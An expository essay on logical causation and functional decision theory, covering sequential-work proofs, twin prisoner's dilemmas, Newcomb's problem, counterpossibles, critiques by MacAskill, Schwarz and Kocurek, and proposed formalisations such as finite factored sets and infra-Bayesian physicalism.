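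### Long chains and hidden shortcuts

To compute the result of applying H a million times in a row, an efficient program must make a million queries in order, except with tiny probability. Extra processors don't help, because each query depends on the previous answer. A protocol that needs a delay can use this computation, but checking the answer directly requires repeating all the work.

In 2013, Mohammad Mahmoody, Tal Moran and Salil Vadhan introduced proofs of sequential work, which are much quicker to check. In a simpler version that Bram Cohen and Krzysztof Pietrzak published in 2018, the prover computes a long series of labels by applying H to earlier labels, then publishes a short summary that makes it infeasible to change any label later. A checker picks labels at random and verifies that each follows from the earlier ones. Someone who skipped a tenth of the sequential steps would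 have about one chance in 38,000 of passing 100 such checks, so the program's output is, unusually, good evidence of how it was computed.

Cryptographers use these theorems to guarantee delays, but the theorems cover only efficient programs that have to treat H as a black box. So they don't on their own establish logical time, which is roughly the idea that H(x) comes before H(H(x)) in an order that belongs to the mathematical facts themselves.

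Repeated squaring shows how such an order can disappear. Suppose we start with 2 and square ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. This gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The last number is the remainder when 2¹⁰²⁴ is divided by 77. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can divide 1,024 by 6 × 10 and use the remainder, 4, as the exponent instead. Since 2⁴ is 16, this gives the right answer without passing through 25 or 9. People who don't know the factors of a very large number have no known shortcut like this, so in practice they have to do the squarings in order.

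## Can logical causation be defined without a computational graph?

Some decision theorists want to reason about mathematical facts as if they had effects, because they think agents who do so make better choices. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, argue for this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. An agent and her psychological twin must each cooperate or defect. They can't communicate, but both know that they reason the same way. The table shows what the agent wins.

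| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory is the view that we should choose the action with the best expected effects. The agent's action has no effect on her twin's, and defecting wins her an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does, so a causal decision theorist defects. The twin reasons the same way, so each leaves with $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

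According to evidential decision theory, we should choose the action that would be the best news. An evidential decision theorist cooperates because her cooperating is a sign that her twin will too. But the standard version of the theory leads to strange advice in other cases. Imagine that smoking is harmless, and that a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Smoking would then be bad news, so the theory implies that we should quit, even though quitting would not affect the lesion.

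Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory that takes the twin into account and ignores the lesion. They point out that the twin computes the same thing as the agent, while the lesion doesn't. When two physical systems compute the same function, they say that the systems' behaviours "subjunctively depend" on that function. If one calculator shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, we can expect another to show 7336 too, even if aliens built it on the far side of the universe. Colour doesn't work this way. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead wouldn't have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

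In functional decision theory, an agent chooses the output of her decision function that would have the best results. To evaluate an output, she imagines the function producing it, changes everything that subjunctively depends on that output, and leaves the rest alone. In a prisoner's dilemma with her twin, the twin's choice changes with hers, so she compares $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation with $1,000 for mutual defection and cooperates.

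The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone and leave an open box containing $1,000. Her prediction relies on a model of the agent's decision function. If the function's output is "one box", the model almost certainly gave the same output, so the agent expects $990,000. If the output is "both boxes", the agent expects $11,000. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box.

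### Tokens and types

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference with the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between tokens and types. The word "banana" contains six letter tokens but only three letter types. In their terms, an agent who follows causal decision theory intervenes on the token "my action is a", and one who follows functional decision theory intervenes on the type.

Merging two calls to a function, as a compiler does, has the same effect, although Yudkowsky and Soares don't make this comparison. Let D be the decision function that both twins use:

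```
Separate calls               Merged call

me   := D(dilemma)           d   := D(dilemma)
twin := D(dilemma)           pay := payoff(d, d)
pay  := payoff(me, twin)
```

Suppose D returns "cooperate", so the agent wins $1,000,000 in both programs. If we set `me` to "defect" in the first program, `twin` stays the same and she wins $1,001,000. If we set `d` to "defect" in the merged program, both players defect and she wins $1,000. An agent who chooses the best-paying intervention will therefore defect in the first program and cooperate in the merged one. Merging is a common optimisation that doesn't change what the program computes, but here it changes the agent's choice from the one made under causal decision theory to the one made under functional decision theory.

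A causal decision theorist can reply that the first program is the better model, since there are two people in two rooms. This is a good reason if the arrows in the graph are meant to represent physical influences. Functional decision theorists want the arrows to represent something else, so they need another reason to prefer the merged program.

They also want to merge more than a compiler would. A compiler merges two calls when it can identify them as the same expression. A twin who used a different method that always gave the same answers as D would still be computing the same function, but no algorithm can detect this in every case. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, go further and allow the twin to run only a close approximation of the agent's algorithm, though they acknowledge that a full theory needs a notion of similarity between algorithms.

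### If 15 were 16

If D returns "cooperate" in this dilemma, it does so in every possible world, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336 in every possible world. A conditional that begins "If D returned 'defect'" is therefore a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" clause couldn't be true. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory is the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles.

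Ideally, they would have an operation that takes any mathematical statement and returns what the world would be like if it were true. They don't know how to define one, so they assume that the agent already has a graph of how changing each mathematical fact would affect everything else. She can then intervene on it as she would on a causal model:

FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

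Here P is the agent's probabilities, G is the graph, x is what she has observed and V is how much she values the outcome. The FDT inside the brackets is the name of a variable in her model, so she can use it before she knows its value. In causal decision theory, she would intervene on a variable for her physical action instead. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out the graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

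Programs A and B from earlier sections show why it is hard to define logical causation without a graph. Both compute a function that returns 15 on the input 3. If the function returned 16 instead, every program for it would also return 16, however the program worked. But we can't tell from the function alone whether 3 × 5 would then be 16, or whether 4 × 4 would be 17.

The answers we get from a graph depend on the program. Suppose a larger program computes y by one of our two methods and then sets `z := x * (x + 2)`. With program A's method, z is calculated separately, so setting y to 16 leaves z at 15. With program B's method, a compiler can merge the two products and replace the last line with `z := y`. After that change, setting y to 16 makes z 16 as well.

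In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) raises a similar question about whether a decision function's answers to other problems would stay the same if its answer to one problem were different. In a lookup table, we can change the entry for 3 without changing the entry for 4. In program A, we could change the output for 3 to 16 by leaving out the final subtraction, but this would also raise the output for 4 from 24 to 25.

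Decision theorists who intervene on functions can ignore the implementation, but they have no rule for what else changes. Intervening on graphs gives them a rule, but its results depend on how somebody wrote the program.

### Supposing the impossible

Schwarz doubts that we have a good model for supposing something impossible. Mathematicians do this in proofs by contradiction, where they accept whatever follows from the supposition, but everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If an agent supposes that her decision function returns "both boxes" when it really returns "one box", she can conclude that the closed box is empty, that it contains a million dollars and that it contains a round square.

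In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) considers the nearest world where 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. Physics relies on arithmetic, so that world might have no atoms or electrons. An agent would learn nothing useful about her boxes by imagining it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if a conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. And agents don't need to evaluate every counterpossible, only those about how predictions would change if their own function had a different output. But being unsure whether a statement is true is different from knowing that it is false and supposing it anyway. Logical induction is a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.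 Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, considers it real progress, but concedes in his replies to MacAskill that it has so far produced only something closer to the conditionals of evidential decision theory.

Schwarz also argues that counterpossible suppositions break the laws of probability. If an agent supposes that 6288 + 1048 is 7337 but remains certain of the basic rules of arithmetic, she is certain both of those rules and of a sum that they rule out.

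In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek (2024) replies that we should separate the agent's language from the theorist's. The agent may use "not" in an unusual sense that lets "A and not A" be true. A theorist describing the agent's beliefs from outside can still use the ordinary "not", and the probabilities will obey the usual laws. On this view, supposing something impossible means temporarily reinterpreting some words.

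This answers the formal objection but doesn't settle which reinterpretation to use. "6288 + 1048 is 7337" would be true if "7337" meant 7336, and also if "+" meant "add, then add 1". The first reinterpretation affects only statements that contain "7337", but the second changes the answer to every sum. Kocurek accepts that the range of interpretations is vast, and thinks that arguably no single graph or ordering works in every case.

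### Supposing a different agent

Perhaps the agent doesn't have to suppose anything impossible. Schwarz suggests that she could suppose "I am the kind of agent who cooperates in this problem", which might well be true. Kocurek similarly points out that "my decision function" is ambiguous. The number of planets could have been nine, even though the number eight could not have been nine. Likewise, the agent could have used a different function, so her decision function could have returned "defect" even though D, the function she actually uses, could not. Most people don't know which function describes their decisions, so Kocurek thinks they don't need to make suppositions about D itself.

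Kocurek, who favours causal decision theory, argues that this reading still gives functional decision theorists the advice they want about Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. But it doesn't suit an agent that is certain that it uses D, and that it would still use D whatever D returned, because such an agent has to suppose something impossible. A person might learn her decision function from brain scans or years of therapy, and an artificial agent might be able to read its own source code.

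Yudkowsky and Soares considered and rejected a similar theory, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different function. They objected that the predictor has a model of D, so the agent must still imagine D behaving differently. This objection doesn't seem decisive. If the predictor studies whoever is in front of her, then in a world where the agent uses another function, the predictor has a model of that function instead.

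The twins are a harder case. If both twins are copies of the same original mind, then a different original would have made them both different. But if they came to use D independently, like the human and alien calculators, then imagining that the agent used a different function gives us no reason to imagine that her twin did too. Kocurek's reading needs a shared history to connect the twins, and an ordinary causal graph would describe that history.

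An agent that has read its own source code can reason in a similar way. Suppose a robot reads its code, turns left as the code requires, and later asks what would have happened if it had turned right. According to a proposal called policy-dependent source code, it would have found that its code was different. (A policy is a rule that gives an action for every sequence of observations.) This involves no contradiction, but something earlier would also have to have been different, such as what the programmers wrote.

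Critics worry that worlds in which the robot was built to act differently might also differ in other ways. Suppose turning left has always paid the robot $10 and turning right has paid $5. In the worlds where programmers built a robot that turns right despite this experience, turning right might usually pay $100. Our robot might then turn right because robots that do so in those worlds usually earn more. A defender replies that it is even stranger to imagine code that maximises money and still turns right. Both sides need to know which other code the robot would have had and how the programmers came to write it, so the proposal replaces the computational graph with a choice of that code and history.

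### The minus-sign calculator

Even if we knew how to intervene on a function, we would need to know which physical systems compute it. MacAskill argues that no fact settles this. He imagines a calculator from a foreign land that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. For 6288 + 1048, it shows −7336. If people there use the minus sign as we do, the calculator adds the numbers and reverses the sign of the answer, but if their minus sign marks positive numbers, it just adds.

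According to MacAskill, whether two physical processes run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret their displays. Whether a predictor's simulation runs the same algorithm as the agent would then depend on how we interpret the simulation's output. Functional decision theory would recommend taking one box under one interpretation and both boxes under another.

One reply is that the foreign calculator depends on the same function as ours, because it must compute our answer before it changes the sign. But we could equally say that our calculator computes the foreign answer and then changes the sign.

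A better reply uses the kind of proof that compiler writers rely on. Suppose the agent is a program written in C, and her twin is written in a variant of C that swaps capital and small letters. The agent can prove that translating a program between the two languages never changes what it does. She can then infer from "my program returns 'cooperate'" that her twin's does too, without running either program. Similarly, we can infer −7336 on the foreign display from 7336 on ours. The inference is enough for her decision, whether or not we say the two systems run the same algorithm.

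Without some limit on the translations, however, the triviality arguments about stones and walls apply again. MacAskill notes that some physical process in the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision function. The agent would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice. Requiring a useful inference helps, because a translation built by first working out all the answers gives the agent no new information. But an inference's usefulness depends on what she already knows and how long she can search for proofs, and she would notice no benefit for a sum as easy as 2 + 2.

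Demski agrees that a good account must exclude the economy. He thinks we need facts about which computations a physical system runs for other reasons too, for example to say which systems suffer, if suffering depends on computation. He also argues that causal decision theorists have a similar problem, since they too assume that the agent already has a graph. A robot that plays repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself might learn more easily that it controls the copy than that the two run on different computers.

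The comparison is partly fair, though a causal graph is easier to test than logical causation. We can press different buttons on one calculator and see whether another responds, but we can't change the sum of 6288 and 1048 to see what else changes. Demski's robot would see its copy match it in many situations, but their shared function has only one output in each, so the robot would never observe what happens when the function returns a different output in the same situation.

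Another objection, from an online discussion of the theory, is that people use "function" for several different things. Most mathematical functions have no finite description, so nobody could implement them. Of those that have an algorithm, only some have one fast enough to run. When a programmer sets out to write a squaring program, it makes some sense to say that squaring explains the program's output. But evolution built the brain without first picking a decision function for it to compute, and we describe the brain's behaviour with a function afterwards. The objector is willing to talk about causes among the steps of an algorithm, but those steps have a computational graph.

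The objector also points out that searching for a proof about a program takes very different steps from running the program. A predictor might prove that the agent will cooperate without running D. MacAskill describes predictors who do even less, such as one who knows only that the agent is Scottish and that Scots tend to take one box. Demski suggests that functional decision theorists could accept taking both boxes in some of these cases. They still need a rule for telling which predictions depend on the agent's function and which are merely correlated with it.

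### Several kinds of logical time

Functional decision theorists wouldn't have to rely on any particular program if mathematical facts had an order of their own, which researchers call logical time. A prediction that uses the output of an agent's decision function would come after that output in logical time, even if the predictor made it years before the agent acted.

One difficulty is that several natural orders conflict. For example, set theorists study very large infinite numbers called inaccessible cardinals and Mahlo cardinals. The existence of a Mahlo cardinal implies that inaccessible cardinals exist, so Mahlo cardinals come first in the order of implication. They come second in the order of discovery, because Hausdorff introduced inaccessible cardinals in 1908 and Mahlo built on his work in 1911. Calculations have a different kind of order, such as when a program must sort the two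 halves of a list before it can merge them. Forced queries to a random function also have an order, but only for efficient programs that can't look inside the function. An agent who has read her own code can look inside D, so that order doesn't apply to her.

Wentworth, in *Against Time in Agent Models*, takes the order directly from a computational graph. Suppose two processes run in parallel, and each has two steps. The first step of process 2 could happen before, between or after the steps of process 1. On a single timeline, we could at best place it level with both of those steps, but they can't be level with each other because the second always comes after the first. Wentworth therefore uses a directed acyclic graph, which has arrows but no loops and can leave some pairs of steps unordered.

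This removes differences that come only from scheduling, so left-first and right-first mergesort can have the same graph. But squaring comes before the output in program A, and program B has no squaring step. Wentworth's order belongs to a particular computation, so anyone who wants an order for the function still has to choose a program.

To decide whether Q would be true if P were, many philosophers rank worlds by similarity to the actual one and check whether Q is true in the most similar world where P is true. Some of them include impossible worlds. *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds* proves that, for statements of arithmetic, using a ranking is equivalent to using an acyclic graph. Suppose a rule assigns an imagined world to each statement. The rule always picks the highest-ranked world where the statement is true, under some ranking, if and only if there is an acyclic graph along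 which every difference between the imagined worlds spreads.

Both conditions are also equivalent to the absence of a "nontrivial cycle". In the simplest such cycle, Q would be true if P were, and P would be true if Q were, but the two suppositions lead to different worlds. A ranking of worlds rules this out. If Q is true in the best world where P is true, then the best Q-world is at least as good as the best P-world. If P is also true in the best Q-world, then the best P-world is at least as good as the best Q-world. The two worlds are therefore equally good, and since the rule allows only one best world for each statement, they are the same world.

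We would get a cycle in program A if we reasoned forwards from `u` but backwards from y. On the input 3, if `u` were 6, y would be 35. If y were 35, we might reason backwards that x was 5 and so `u` was 6. Each supposition leads to the other, but x is 3 under the first and 5 under the second.

The proof constructs the theorem's graph from the ranking, with a node for each imagined world, so the graph needn't belong to any program. Someone who ranks impossible worlds can therefore ignore how programs work, but choosing the ranking amounts to choosing a graph.

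### Using proofs instead of programs

A commenter on that theorem suggests taking the graph from an automated theorem prover. Each theorem would have arrows from the statements used in the first proof that the prover found. Another prover might find a different proof first, so we would have to choose a prover instead of a program. The commenter also sees a problem with false suppositions. Once the prover derives a contradiction, it can prove anything, and the graph no longer resembles the one for true arithmetic.

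Another view, counterfactual nonrealism, is that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Before the agent decides, she doesn't know what she will do, so she can look for proofs of statements such as "if I take the $10, I gain $10" and choose the action with the best provable result. She uses "if" in the logician's sense, in which a conditional is true whenever its "if" clause is false.

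Defining logical causation by what can be proved can give wrong answers. Suppose a program has to choose between $5 and $10, and its search first finds a proof that it will take the $5. It can then prove "if I take the $10, I gain nothing", because it has proved that it won't take the $10, and a conditional with a false antecedent is true. So it takes the $5, as it proved it would. Whether this happens depends on the proof system and the order of the search, so the definition relies on these instead of on a computational graph. The results also depend on what the observer knows, because an observer who knows which action the program took can prove anything about what would follow from the other.

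Donald Hobson proposes making a graph of the statements themselves. Each line joins two statements that a single rule converts into each other, such as "p and q" and "q and p". Every rule works in both directions, so the lines have no arrows, and a proof is a path through the graph. Hobson hopes to base logical counterfactuals on something like the length of these paths.

Path lengths depend on the language, though. Suppose one language for the integers has the operation a, which adds 1, and the operation b, which subtracts 1. One of its rules lets us delete ab. A second language has f, which adds 2, g, which subtracts 3, and h, which adds 5. Its rules let us delete fffgg, exchange f and hg, and swap h with a neighbouring f or g. We can translate a as ffg and b as fg. Deleting ab takes one step in the first language. In the second, the translation of ab is ffgfg, and deleting it takes four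 steps:

```
ffgfg → ffghgg → ffhggg → fffgg → (nothing)
```

Hobson suggests considering all equivalent languages and giving more weight to simpler ones. This would reduce dependence on any one language, but we would have to choose a measure of simplicity.

Bunthut, in *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals*, tries to intervene on Hobson's graph. Changing the truth value of one statement isn't enough, because the same conclusions could still be proved from its double negation. Bunthut therefore chooses a set of statements that together block every path to a conclusion, gives them new truth values and works out what follows downstream. This gives a definition for a whole set of suppositions. For a single one, such as "D returns 'defect'", Bunthut doesn't know which set to choose, and hopes for a proof that every reasonable choice would give the same result. With such a proof,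 the definition would no longer depend on which set we choose, but it would still depend on the language.

### Using information instead of steps

In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) starts with a finite set of possibilities instead of a program or proof. He chooses some questions about them, called factors, so that every combination of answers picks out exactly one possibility. A question's history is the smallest set of factors whose answers determine its answer. One question comes before another if its history is contained in the other's.

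Circuit M compares two pairs of bits and then compares the results. If its four input bits are the factors, the history of "does the first pair match?" contains two bits and the history of the output contains all four, so the match comes before the output. The order is the same for circuit M* and for a lookup table for the same function, because it depends only on the inputs and the function. It therefore survives every function-preserving transformation.

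In Program A, however, none of the variables x, `u`, `v` and y comes strictly before another. On the inputs from 0 to 5, each takes six different values, so any one of them determines the others, and all four have the same history.

The order for the circuit also depends on which factors we choose. We can describe the same 16 possibilities using the first bit, whether the first pair matches, the third bit and the output as factors. To work out whether the second pair matches, we then need to know the output and whether the first pair matches, so the output comes before the second match.

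Using the inputs as factors makes sense if someone can set each bit separately. Statistics can sometimes help identify factors too, since factors should vary independently. Neither idea helps much with pure mathematics, because the questions of arithmetic have only one consistent combination of answers, and a set with one possibility has no interesting order. To get an interesting order, we would have to include impossible worlds and decide which ones.

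Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, do allow for different mathematical answers, and connect them with physics. Each of their hypotheses is about pairs of a way computations could turn out and a state of the physical world. The bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations the universe runs. For example, if the physical world would vary with the first digit of π but not with later ones, the universe computes only the first digit. This requires a more cautious kind of uncertainty than a single probability distribution, because with ordinary probabilities the bridge transform would imply that more or less every program is always running.

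For the twins, one hypothesis might allow only pairs in which both players do what D returns. Supposing that D returns "defect" would then change both actions. Another hypothesis might connect D only to the agent's action and treat her twin's cooperation as a separate fact about the world. Whether D affects the twin's action therefore depends on the choice of hypothesis, instead of on the choice between the merged and unmerged programs.

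If D really returns "cooperate", an agent can't tell the two hypotheses apart by observation, because both predict that both twins will cooperate. They differ only about what would happen if D returned "defect", which she can never observe, so her preference for one over the other has to come from the assumptions she started with.
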